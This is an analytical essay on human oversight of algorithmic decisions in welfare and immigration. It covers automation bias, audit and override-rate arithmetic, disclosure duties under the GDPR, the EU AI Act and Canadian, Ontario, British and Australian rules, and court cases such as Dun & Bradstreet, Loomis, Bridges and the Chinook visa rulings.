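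Many of the failures he cites also involve predictions about what somebody will do, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and people are generally worse than statistical models at such forecasts. Much of a benefits officer's work instead concerns facts that she can find out, such as what an employer paid in March. The compliance officers whom Robodebt replaced could obtain employers' pay records. But as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks that do have a knowable answer, such as flying a plane or diagnosing an illness, so an officer who can find out the facts may still not check them.

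A human check also serves the public-law purposes of hearing the claimant and answering to a court. Green could reply that an agency can hold a proper hearing without an officer approving every score. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer proper review on request to approval of every score.

Public approval is the weaker half of Green's proposal. Australia's disability law shows that a democratic vote does not ensure a careful decision. The people a welfare program harms are often a minority with little influence. Approval would also take time, and an agency with dozens of systems could not put them all through a public process. Green limits the scheme to high-stakes uses, but somebody would have to define those uses, and the definition would have the same problems as the lists and scores that governments already use as triggers.

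The demand for evidence holds despite these objections. Even if oversight sometimes works, an agency should find out whether its own version does before telling the public that a person is checking. Green's point about blame also holds, even where reviewers are good. A law could require human review and still make the head of the agency answerable for choosing the program and for the conditions in which staff review it.

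He defines human oversight as judgment at the moment when a program produces a particular result, so his criticism does not apply to an official who compares refusal rates between groups every month and can suspend the program.

### Remedies for rubber-stamping

An agency might ask the officer to record her own decision before seeing the program's, like the triage nurse. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with an algorithm's help. The evidence is direct, but the participants were mostly members of the public doing short tasks online, a setting very unlike a benefits office. The record would also show the agency every case in which an officer had the right answer and then changed it to match the program, which is a very clear measure of automation bias.

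Most systems make agreement easier than disagreement. In Allegheny County, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag but not to accept one. Requiring a written reason in both cases would remove the temptation to agree to save time. The evidence for this is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, but that research did not test written reasons in welfare offices. Officers could easily paste "I have considered all the evidence" into every file. A better form would require them to name the document that supports the result. An officer who has to cite the March bank statement, for example, is more likely to have opened it, and another official can check whether it supports the result.

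The formula shows why flagging uncertain cases for review is appealing. Suppose a program makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 cases, which contain 200 of those errors. If officers wrongly change 2 per cent of correct decisions (*f*), reviewing the flagged cases helps when they catch more than 8 per cent of the errors there. In the other 9,000 cases, they would have to catch more than 58 per cent.

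Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways of doing this under British law. The program can withhold an uncertain prediction, so that the official decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the program gives one answer a probability of 100 per cent, and 1 when it gives each answer 50 per cent. A threshold of about 0.81 would flag every case in which the probability of fraud lies between 25 and 75 per cent.

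A program's predictions are often less certain for some groups than for others. It has usually seen fewer past cases from a small minority, so it flags more of that group's claims as uncertain. If it withholds those predictions, members of the group wait longer and depend more on the habits of individual officers. Sargeant and colleagues think this carries a substantial risk of unlawful discrimination. They prefer showing the prediction with a warning, because the official still sees it, but they are unsure how the warning affects the quality of decisions. People often misread information about uncertainty.

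A program can also assign high confidence to a wrong result, as may have happened with Allegheny's false zeros, so officers need to review some unflagged files too.

Agencies can measure *d* by planting errors, as airports do to test their screeners. If an agency adds 100 false files a month and officers catch 30, its best estimate of *d* is 30 per cent. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 21 and 39 per cent, so a single month cannot quite establish that officers fall short of the 38 per cent they need. Four months at the same rate, with 400 files, would narrow the range to between about 25 and 35 per cent. It is unknown how much planting errors improves benefits officers' attention, but it would at least give them the feedback that professionals in the European experiment lacked. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025)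 recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

The planted files have to resemble real mistakes, because an officer may learn to spot an invented claimant who is 140 years old and still miss late wages. The agency must also keep the planted files out of the payment system, and should tell staff that it uses them. If managers punish officers for every miss, officers may overturn results at the slightest doubt, which raises *f*.

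Auditing the results an officer accepted can reveal the program's errors that she missed. In the first example, the officer overrode 340 results and accepted 9,660, of which 350 were wrong. Her override rate of 3.4 per cent suggests that she was attentive, even though she missed those errors. A second official who decided 300 of the accepted cases afresh, without seeing either earlier answer, would expect to find about 11 errors. The agency should also audit her overrides, since 190 of the 340 were mistakes. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by overturning correct results.

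Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend regular monitoring of decisions made with AI and, based on discussions with experts and participants, suggest reviewing overrides for bias. Their experiment did not test either kind of audit. The case for audits is mostly arithmetic, since an agency that looks only at disagreements cannot count the errors its officers let through. The second official can be wrong too, so when the two officials differ, the agency should look more closely at the documents rather than automatically correct the first decision.

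An agency could take most of these measurements before it launches a program, as Green's proposal would require. It could choose 1,000 old claims, establish the right answers from complete records, and have one group of officers decide them with the program's help and another group without it. At 12 minutes a file, the two groups would need 400 hours in total, slightly less than a month's work for the three officers in the earlier example. Running the program alone on the same claims would cost almost nothing. If officers alone made the fewest mistakes, the agency would have no good reason to give them the program's recommendations. If the program alone made the fewest, the agency would have to defend the human check on other grounds, such as the claimant's right to a hearing, and design the check to provide that hearing.

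## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

An agency can audit its officers' decisions to find out how well human oversight works, but people who were refused a benefit won't see the results unless the agency publishes them. They may not even know that software scored their claims. Laws and policies on automated decisions contain four kinds of disclosure duty, which require agencies to inform different people at different times.

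| Disclosure | Who mainly uses it | When | What it should let them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Journalists, researchers, welfare advisers, legislators | Before launch or soon after | Find out that the system exists and what it does |
| Notice | The claimant | Before the decision | Supply facts that the program may miss |
| Explanation | The claimant | With the decision or after it | Decide whether to appeal, and with what evidence |
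| Named contact | Anyone affected | At any time | Get an answer that the documents don't give |

An agency can meet one of these duties and neglect the others. For example, it might list its fraud-scoring program in a public register for years without telling any refused claimants about it.

### Public records of the systems in use

The UK government first published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing the tools that public bodies use, in November 2021. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed part for experts. The standard became mandatory for central departments and their arm's-length bodies in 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The government kept its promise to publish,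 by the end of that year, a record of every relevant tool that departments had identified by March. By April 2026 the register held 125 records.

Without an independent count of tools, nobody can tell what share the 125 records represent. The promise covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, and it left out the public bodies attached to those departments. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares the British and Chinese registers, describes the British records as self-declared, with no outside review or verification. A senior official in each organisation is accountable for keeping its records accurate and complete, but that official works for the organisation, which might prefer to leave a tool out.

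Canadian departments publish their impact assessments, and on 28 November 2025 the government also launched a register of AI systems (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Its entries give details such as a system's users, status, data sources and supplier. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that the register obscures operators' training and discretion. For example, an entry might name the supplier of a fraud-scoring program without stating whether officers may reject its scores.

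They also found that departments use 86 per cent of the systems internally, for efficiency. Internal tools can still affect the public, because they include systems that show fraud scores to benefits officers.

The Government of Canada plans a second version of the register by the end of 2026. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on how departments trained each model, how they check its quality and who is accountable for it. The public consultation had finished by June 2026, but the government had not yet published its report on the responses.

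The EU's AI Act will create a database of high-risk systems. Providers must register a system before putting it on the market, and public authorities must register their use of it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. These registration duties, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, should have little practical effect before December 2027.

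*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, looking for 23 kinds of information. Most registers had fields for basic descriptions, but few had fields for appeals, risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation. Registers with longer forms often had many blank fields.

Das and Guha distinguish information that a register never requests from information that it requests but agencies leave out. The distinction is useful because a government can quickly add a missing question to its form, but someone has to follow up with agencies that don't complete it. Where two registers covered the same country, they listed only some of the same systems, so neither should be treated as a complete list.

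### Australia: 4 agencies out of 23

The best figures on compliance come from *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information. Australian law already requires agencies to publish "operational information", meaning the rules and practices they use in decisions that affect the public. In October 2025 the OAIC examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that have statutory authority to automate decisions, to test whether a member of the public could discover through simple searches that an agency did so.

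| What the agency published | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 | 17% |
| It mentions automated decision-making but does not confirm that it uses it | 9 | 39% |
| No mention | 10 | 43% |

The four were the tax office, Services Australia, and the veterans' affairs and health departments. Services Australia had a web page on the types of automation it used, and the tax office had published a simple case study. None of the four clearly explained how it used automation in practice, and none of the 23 had published a policy on automation.

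The compliance rate is 17 per cent only if all 23 agencies automate decisions, and some may not. The OAIC did not ask agencies whether they did. It searched for outside evidence, such as news reports, and concluded that two agencies were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, although the table in its appendix marks three. If only those two and the four that disclosed automate decisions, the rate is 67 per cent. The regulator could not narrow this range after searching 23 websites, so a claimant has little chance of doing so.

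One agency stated publicly that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but the OAIC found that a program calculated the agency's fees. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but most readers would conclude from it that a person was involved in every charge.

The OAIC bears some responsibility for the poor results, because its guidelines had never told agencies that automated decision-making counted as operational information. It is now revising them, as the Attorney-General's Department has noted. The law already forbids an agency from disadvantaging someone under an unpublished rule if she could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. For example, if a program treats an undated payslip as missing, a claimant could argue that she would have supplied a dated one had she known the rule.

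Australian agencies have two further disclosure duties. Since February 2025, most have had to publish a statement on their use of AI, but ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or contained little information. From 10 December 2026, agencies must also disclose in their privacy policies automated decisions that use personal information and may significantly affect someone's rights or interests, according to briefing notes in OAIC's *FOIREQ25 464 Documents released*. A claimant may therefore have to look in three places other than the letter about her case.

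### Notice before the decision

Canada's federal directive, in the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires departments to post a plain-language notice for systems at impact level II and above. The notice must appear wherever the department deals with clients, whether online, in person, by mail or by telephone. At levels III and IV, the department must also publish a plain-language description of the system.

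The deduction for good safeguards can move a system from level II to level I, which removes the requirement to give notice. But better privacy controls, for example, do not seem to reduce a person's interest in knowing that software helps decide her claim.

Under the GDPR, an agency must tell people about solely automated decisions, whether it collects their data from them or from someone else. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. From December 2027, the AI Act will require agencies to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

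A notice is most useful if it helps claimants decide what to do. "We may use automated tools to process your claim" gives them nothing to act on. If the application form stated that a program compares bank deposits with declared income, a claimant whose employer had paid her late could attach a letter explaining the late payment. The agency would then have the letter before the program flagged her, and it might avoid an investigation.

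### Explanation after the decision

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had calculated by computer that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Its answer even suggested that her credit was good.

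An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was inadequate, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The firm would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over a year, so that she could check the accuracy of this information.

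In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. A firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A firm also cannot refuse to give an explanation on the ground that its system is too complicated.

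The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different data. Under that approach, the benefits agency might tell a claimant, "If your March deposits had matched the income you declared, we would have approved your claim," so the claimant would know which fact to dispute.

However, an explanation of this kind can be accurate and still conceal that the rule is wrong. In the earlier Robodebt example, the software spread the $23,400 a woman earned in half a year over the whole year. The agency could have told her truthfully that she would have had no debt if her employer had reported $3,900 or less. She would have learned nothing about the averaging, which was the unlawful part. The Court's main test would have required the agency to disclose the averaging because it was part of the procedure actually applied.

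Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by officials. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it too depends on the postponed high-risk rules. An agency that rubber-stamps the system's output would have to disclose this to explain the system's role honestly. If an officer saw a score of 84, spent a minute on the file and agreed, the explanation would have to include that.

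Canada adjusts the explanation to the system's impact level. For lower-impact systems, the department may publish a general explanation of common results. For higher-impact ones, it must send an explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service, including any relevant ways to challenge it. The second approach is much better for claimants, since few people would search a government website for a general explanation that doesn't address their own case.

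### Somebody to ask

A claimant may still have a question that the letter doesn't answer, such as whether the agency received her payslip. The GDPR requires public authorities to give people the contact details of a data-protection officer, who knows the law on personal data but usually cannot reopen a benefit claim. The senior official responsible for a British transparency record is not responsible for individual cases.

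Ontario's section 6 has a more promising design, because the person who oversees the system must also provide information about it. If that person is the caseworker, a telephone call can lead directly to a correction. This need not take much staff time. If 200 of the 1,000 people refused in a month called for ten minutes each, the agency would need about 33 hours. The calls would also alert the agency to faults early. If a dozen callers in one week report that the program counted late wages as hidden income, the agency should check the program as well as their files.

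### When adding an official removes the duty to inform

Many disclosure duties apply only if software makes the decision alone, so an agency can avoid them by having an officer sign the decision. The table shows which duties still apply when an officer signs.

| Duty to inform the claimant | Software decides alone | Officer sees the score and signs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR notice and explanation | Owed | Not owed if she contributes genuinely; disputed if her review is token |
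| UK safeguards | Owed | Not owed if her involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Owed for listed high-risk systems | Still owed |
| Canada's directive | Notice owed from level II | Still owed |
| Ontario, section 6 | Owed if cabinet prescribes the circumstances | Still owed, unless cabinet prescribes only decisions with no human involvement |

There is a principled case for ending the GDPR duties when an officer genuinely decides. If she disregarded the score and refused the claim because of a bank statement, explaining the score wouldn't tell the claimant why the claim was refused. But seeing the score first may change how the officer reads the statement, perhaps without her realizing it. Claimants can't raise this possibility if nobody tells them there was a score.

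In the EU, the claimant could still ask for her fraud score if she suspected that it existed. Her general right to see her personal data applies whoever made the decision, and the Court treated the profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated about CK as data that CK could see.

Canada's directive avoids the problem by requiring notice that a system makes the decision "in whole or in part", so adding an officer does not remove the duty. Under Ontario's section 6, the same prescribed circumstances trigger both disclosure and oversight, so an agency cannot use one to avoid the other.

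If the same trigger governs disclosure and oversight, an agency that wrongly classifies its program as a simple calculation denies claimants both the human check and the notice that might have led one of them to complain that the check was missing. Governments would do better to require disclosure in more cases than they require oversight. Telling 10,000 people that software helps to assess their claims takes little work, whereas reviewing the claims would take 2,000 hours. Canada partly does this by requiring notice from level II and human decisions from level III, and Ontario's cabinet could do it by prescribing different circumstances for sections 5 and 6.

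### "A human reviewed this"

Suppose the refusal letter includes the sentence "A member of our staff reviewed this decision." The claimant learns that the agency accepts some responsibility for a human check, and that there should be a person who can answer for it. Few claimants would guess that, in the EU or the UK, this reassuring sentence may also mean that the agency does not regard the decision as solely automated and believes they lack the rights that apply to solely automated decisions.

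The letter leaves out nearly everything that would show whether the review was worth having. The claimant cannot tell whether it took place before the refusal or afterwards, what the program had recommended, which documents the officer opened, or whether she was allowed to disagree. A more useful letter might read:

> A computer program flagged your claim because deposits in March were $600 more than the income you declared. An officer then checked your March bank statement. She could have rejected the program's result, but she found no document explaining the deposits. If your employer paid you late, you can send us a payslip or a letter from them, and an officer will look at your claim again.

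The claimant now knows what went wrong and how to fix it. An agency could put the same sentence about the bank statement in every letter, but this would be harder if the letter took its wording from the officer's record of the document she relied on.

Public registers can mislead in the same way. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that British records describe the role of trained staff when officials use a tool to speed up decisions. These descriptions help readers understand how a department intends the system to work, but not whether staff ever disagree with the tool.

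### Override rates as public evidence

An agency could publish how often they do. Suppose its program makes 10,000 recommendations a month, an audit finds that 5 per cent of them are wrong, and officials override 0.3 per cent. The program has made 500 errors, and officials have changed 30 results. Even if every override was right, they corrected only 6 per cent of the errors. In general,

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ program's error rate

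The real share is lower if some overrides were mistakes. If ten of the 30 were wrong, officials corrected 20 errors, or 4 per cent, and introduced ten new ones.

The override rate proves nothing without the error rate. The table shows what the same 30 overrides could mean for three different programs.

| Program's error rate | Errors in 10,000 recommendations | Most that 30 overrides can correct |
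|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 30% |
| 5% | 500 | 6% |

Officials using the most accurate program may be doing a perfect job if they override 0.3 per cent of its recommendations. A low override rate can also result from how an agency records corrections. For example, if an Australian aged care assessor changed a result through the planned editing function, the department would not record an override. A high rate does not guarantee quality, because officials may be overturning correct results.

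Auditors have to examine the program's recommendations before officials change them. Suppose officials override 5 per cent of 10,000 recommendations, and an audit finds errors in 5 per cent of the final decisions. Dividing the override rate by the error rate suggests that officials could have caught every error, even though 500 remain. If every override was correct, the program originally made 1,000 errors and officials caught half of them.

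Even a small version of the audit can expose a serious problem. If an agency checks 300 recommendations at random and finds 15 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 3 and 8 per cent. If officials override only 0.3 per cent of recommendations, they could have corrected at most 4 to 10 per cent of the errors. Even 10 per cent would be hard to reconcile with a public claim that staff carefully review every case.

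Australia's disability agency must report annually on replaced results. Canadian officials proposed override records in 2024, but their proposal did not require departments to publish them. Neither the report nor the records would be very informative without an error rate from an independent audit.

A useful public record would also separate overrides by direction. If 28 of the 30 turned a payment into a refusal, officials almost never corrected a wrong refusal, which the total alone would not show. The agency could add the number of appeals, how many succeeded, and the typical time officers spend on a file. It should publish these figures for each program rather than each officer, so that officers don't treat them as personal targets.

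### Secrets, fraud, cost and unread notices

Companies that sell scoring software often claim that its workings are a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court held that the firm must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

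This is fair in principle but slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the Court's judgment, in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. A government agency can avoid most of the delay by settling the matter before it buys the software, when a supplier that wants the contract has a strong reason to agree. Canada's 2023 directive requires departments to keep the right to access and test proprietary systems, and to let outside experts audit them.

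The fear that disclosure will help fraudsters is more reasonable. If a program flags claimants whose deposits exceed their declared income by more than $500, publishing that threshold would show dishonest claimants how much they can hide. The kind of explanation the Court suggested could also reveal the threshold, because a claimant with a $600 discrepancy who learns that she would have passed with $100 less can work it out. The agency could instead tell her which deposits caused the flag, without the threshold, and she could defend herself just as well. The GDPR also allows national law to restrict these rights for reasons such as preventing crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

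The argument that secrecy prevents fraud does not cover facts that claimants cannot change. The Dutch tax authority's model used nationality as a risk indicator, and no claimant could have acquired Dutch citizenship to appear less risky. Keeping the indicator secret stopped parents from objecting to discrimination without preventing any fraud.

Disclosure also takes staff time, especially if a register covers minor tools such as spam filters. Das and Guha found blanks in the longer forms, which suggests that asking agencies for more information does not reliably produce it. A government might get better results from a short compulsory record of what the system decides, who may override it, how often they do, and how to complain.

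The hardest objection to answer is that most people will never read these disclosures. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's algorithm register, warns that registers may further burden citizens who are poorly prepared to understand them, but also suggests that they can help officials keep track of their own systems. A register can therefore be worthwhile even if no claimant opens it. A welfare adviser who sees the same strange refusal ten times can also use it to look up the program responsible.

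The claimant is most likely to read the letter that stops her payments, so the agency should put the explanation near the top of that letter. It can test the wording cheaply by showing a draft to 20 people who have claimed benefits and asking what they would do next. If most of them don't know which document to send, the agency needs to rewrite the letter.

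## What happens when the human check is missing or empty

Suppose a claimant reads in her refusal letter that an officer checked her March bank statement, and later finds out that nobody opened it. A court might annul the refusal, so that the agency has to decide again. A regulator might fine the agency or order it to stop using the program. The claimant might receive compensation, or the officer might face discipline, though under some laws nothing happens.

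### What each regime attaches to a breach

| Regime | The decision itself | Orders and penalties | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | National law determines whether a court annuls it | The regulator can ban the processing, and can fine a public body up to €20 million if the member state allows such fines | For proven harm |
| UK safeguards | A court may annul it on public-law grounds | The regulator can order the agency to stop, and can fine it up to £17.5 million | For proven harm |
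| EU AI Act, listed uses from December 2027 | The Act does not deal with it | Authorities can order a correction or withdrawal, and can fine a public body up to €15 million if the member state allows it | None under the Act |
| Canada's directive | A court may annul it on public-law grounds | Internal measures, including discipline | None under the directive |
| Ontario's Act | It stays valid despite the breach | None | None under the Act |

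The fines are a limited threat to public bodies. EU governments can exempt their own agencies, and since 2022 the British regulator has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them. This makes some sense because a fine on a benefits agency comes out of public money, but a reprimand doesn't help the person whose claim the agency refused.

Annulment helps her more, although it usually gets her a new decision rather than the benefit itself. Courts reviewing government decisions mostly consider whether the agency acted lawfully and leave the merits to the agency. Sales expects this kind of review to fill the gaps in countries without a comprehensive AI statute. He notes that data-protection law has produced few precedents, because complaints go first to the regulator and much of the litigation takes place in a tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts. A claimant's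 prospects therefore depend heavily on how judges respond when an agency says a person made the decision.

### Visa refusals prepared with Chinook

Canadian judges have answered that question repeatedly in cases about Chinook, a tool that visa officers use to process applications. The immigration department describes it as an Excel-based tool that displays information from the main case system and has no decision-making algorithm (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*). One part of Chinook sorts an applicant's details into columns, and another offers the officer standard reasons for refusal, which she can adapt. Chinook does not score applicants, so the danger is that an officer picks a standard reason without reading the application.

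In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court of Canada case, an Iranian man had applied for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. After five months, an officer refused the application, doubting that he would leave Canada when his permit ended. The applicant argued that software had replaced human judgment and that the decision could not be reasonable until the government explained how it had done so.

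Justice Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which goes further than the department's description of Chinook. But the evidence was that an officer had made the decision, and a court only had to ask whether the procedure was fair and the result reasonable. Treating the use of software as relevant, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance".

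The result is easy to defend. The officer's notes criticised a profit forecast of more than $540,000 with no evidence of any clients, a low salary for the engineer and the lack of a warehouse, so someone had evidently read the business plan. The reasoning is more troubling because it would apply equally to an officer who had read nothing. The government confirmed in a June 2023 statement, recorded by openparliament.ca, that only an officer can refuse an application, so it can say of every refusal that an officer made the decision.

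Other applicants did better when they attacked the reasons instead of the tool. Karas and Asadi describe four of the cases:

- In *Raja* (2023), the applicant argued that Chinook let officers work too fast to be fair. He lost, because he had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to miss anything.
- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of standard phrases that Chinook appeared to have generated. The judge did not object to standard phrases as such, but he found the reasons illogical and annulled the refusal.
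- In *Khosravi* (2023), a student had explained her change of career in some detail and the officer barely responded. The judge found that the officer had not adequately considered her study plan. He did not find that Chinook was to blame, but warned that a tool that gives an officer a truncated view of an application may lead to an unreasonable decision.
- In *Mehrara* (2024), the officer could not see why a self-employed workshop manager would want to study, although the applicant had explained exactly that. The refusal fell for this reason, and the objections to Chinook failed.

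None of these judges annulled a refusal because an official had merely approved a program's output, and Karas and Asadi mention no such ruling in their July 2026 survey. The courts look for reasons that don't fit the evidence, as a sign that the check was empty, so they catch a careless officer who writes bad reasons but miss one who selects a plausible paragraph without ever opening the file.

The cases may also be a poor guide to decisions about benefits. Visa applicants have no right to enter Canada, so the courts require only a low level of procedural fairness. A claimant who meets the conditions in a benefit statute is entitled to the money, and can reasonably ask for a higher level of fairness.

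### Written warnings about a risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to make the human check work through instructions. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a program that rated him a high risk on all three of its scales.

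Loomis argued that he could not challenge a formula that its owner kept secret. The court replied that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, and could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may the score be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that:

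- the owner has refused to disclose how the program weighs its factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- some studies suggest that the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody has yet checked the program's accuracy on offenders in Wisconsin
- its designers did not intend it for sentencing.

A judge would learn more from these specific warnings than from a general notice about automation bias, but she would not learn what to do with a score of 8. In the European hiring experiment, a warning about discrimination did little to change what professionals chose, which gives some reason to doubt that warnings are enough.

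The court's treatment of Loomis himself is harder to accept. The trial judge gave three reasons for ruling out probation, one of which was that the risk assessment suggested Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but only at a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged it. The Supreme Court still concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight. It upheld the sentence even though the judge had not seen most of the warnings it now considered necessary.

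The judge was probably sincere, since the offences and Loomis's record could support the sentence. But people are often wrong about what influenced them, and a judge defending his own sentence has an interest in the answer. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that judges must record a meaningful process of reasoning about such tools. If they do so at the time, an appeal court need not rely on what they later recall. Canadian courts are already stricter about lawyers who try to add reasons to a decision afterwards. Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court remits case*, reports that a judge would not let the government's counsel fill obvious gaps in a visa officer's reasons.

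### An officer's check does not answer a complaint of bias

South Wales Police used live facial recognition to compare people passing a camera with a watchlist. Two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before anyone was stopped because of it. Under the public sector equality duty, British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the force had not met this duty because it had never found out whether the program was biased by race or sex. The lower court rejected his claim, partly because it regarded this human check as an important safeguard.

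In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed that a human check on each match could fulfil the equality duty. The duty concerns what an authority finds out before and while it uses a policy, and the check comes later. People also make mistakes in identifying strangers, which is why English judges warn juries about eyewitnesses. Finally, Bridges's complaint was that the force had not investigated the software, which an officer looking at one match cannot do.

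The force had offered figures from a constable who reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no bias. Alerts about women were wrong 82 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for men. He attributed many of the false alerts about women to two people on the watchlist with unusually generic features. About 98 per cent of both the true and the false alerts concerned white people.

The court found these figures insufficient because they left out everyone who had passed the camera without an alert. For example, a camera might scan 10,000 white people and wrongly flag 100, and scan 100 black people and wrongly flag three. White people would make up 97 per cent of the false alerts, even though the program was three times as likely to misidentify a black person. The force could not compare error rates in this way because it had deleted the images of people who triggered no alert, to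 protect their privacy. The supplier would not release details of the program's training data. The court thought this understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to investigate.

Bridges won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. The judges did not order it to stop using the technology or pay damages, and the parties had agreed that a declaration was enough.

The ruling is more useful to claimants than its modest remedy suggests. Bridges only had to show that the force had not investigated the program, which the force's own documents largely established. He did not have to prove that any officer had approved a match without thinking. Haghshenas could not bring a similar claim about bias testing under Canada's directive because it gives him no rights.

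### Proving that nobody looked

Canadian courts presume that an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. An applicant who says that the officer did not read her file must therefore overcome both this presumption and a signed decision letter. Courts need some such rule because officials cannot mention every document in every decision. The presumption made sense when officials worked from paper files, but it is less reliable when software supplies both the summary of the file and the reasons for refusal.

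In a case filed in 2025 about a man living in Kuwait, the Federal Court of Canada held that the presumption could not rescue a decision that lacked proper justification. But this helps only applicants who can show that the officer's reasons were inadequate. Another applicant, Juárez, pointed out that the officer's reasons and the statement that Chinook had been used had the same time stamp. The court replied that this did not show how long the officer had spent on the application. That is correct, because an officer may read for 20 minutes and then save everything at once.

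A more detailed log could show whether an official had really reviewed a case. It might show a benefits officer opening a file at 10:14:05, seeing a score of 84 and signing the refusal at 10:14:58, without opening the payslip. Fifty-three seconds is suspicious but not conclusive, because an obvious case takes little time. The unopened payslip is stronger evidence, unless she read it elsewhere. How often she overrides the score would also be relevant. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, so an office that disagreed in only 0.3 per cent would need to explain why.

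The claimant has several ways to seek these records, all of them uncertain.

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista of the Federal Court of Canada refused the applicants' request for the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and any risk indicators, which are warnings that the system attaches to certain applications. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains why. The notes revealed the officer's thoughts, whereas a court reviews her reasons. The spreadsheet only rearranged information held elsewhere, and the system had flagged no risk indicator in this case. The applicants had also estimated how little time the officer had for each file, but the judge called their assumptions untested. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, an applicant who thinks the record is incomplete should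 ask for a production order under the court's rules. The applicant must then persuade a judge that the missing records are relevant, which often only the records themselves would show.

In Britain, the **duty of candour** requires an agency facing judicial review to give the court all the material that explains its decision, whether or not the claimant knows to ask for it. Sales warns, however, that an audit trail is useful only if people can understand it.

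Administrative Law Matters suggests that critics of government software concentrate on access-to-information requests and changes to the law. In the EU, people can also use their right to see their own data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that this right covers when and why staff consulted the data, but generally not the employees' names. A claimant could therefore learn that nobody had consulted her file on the day of the refusal.

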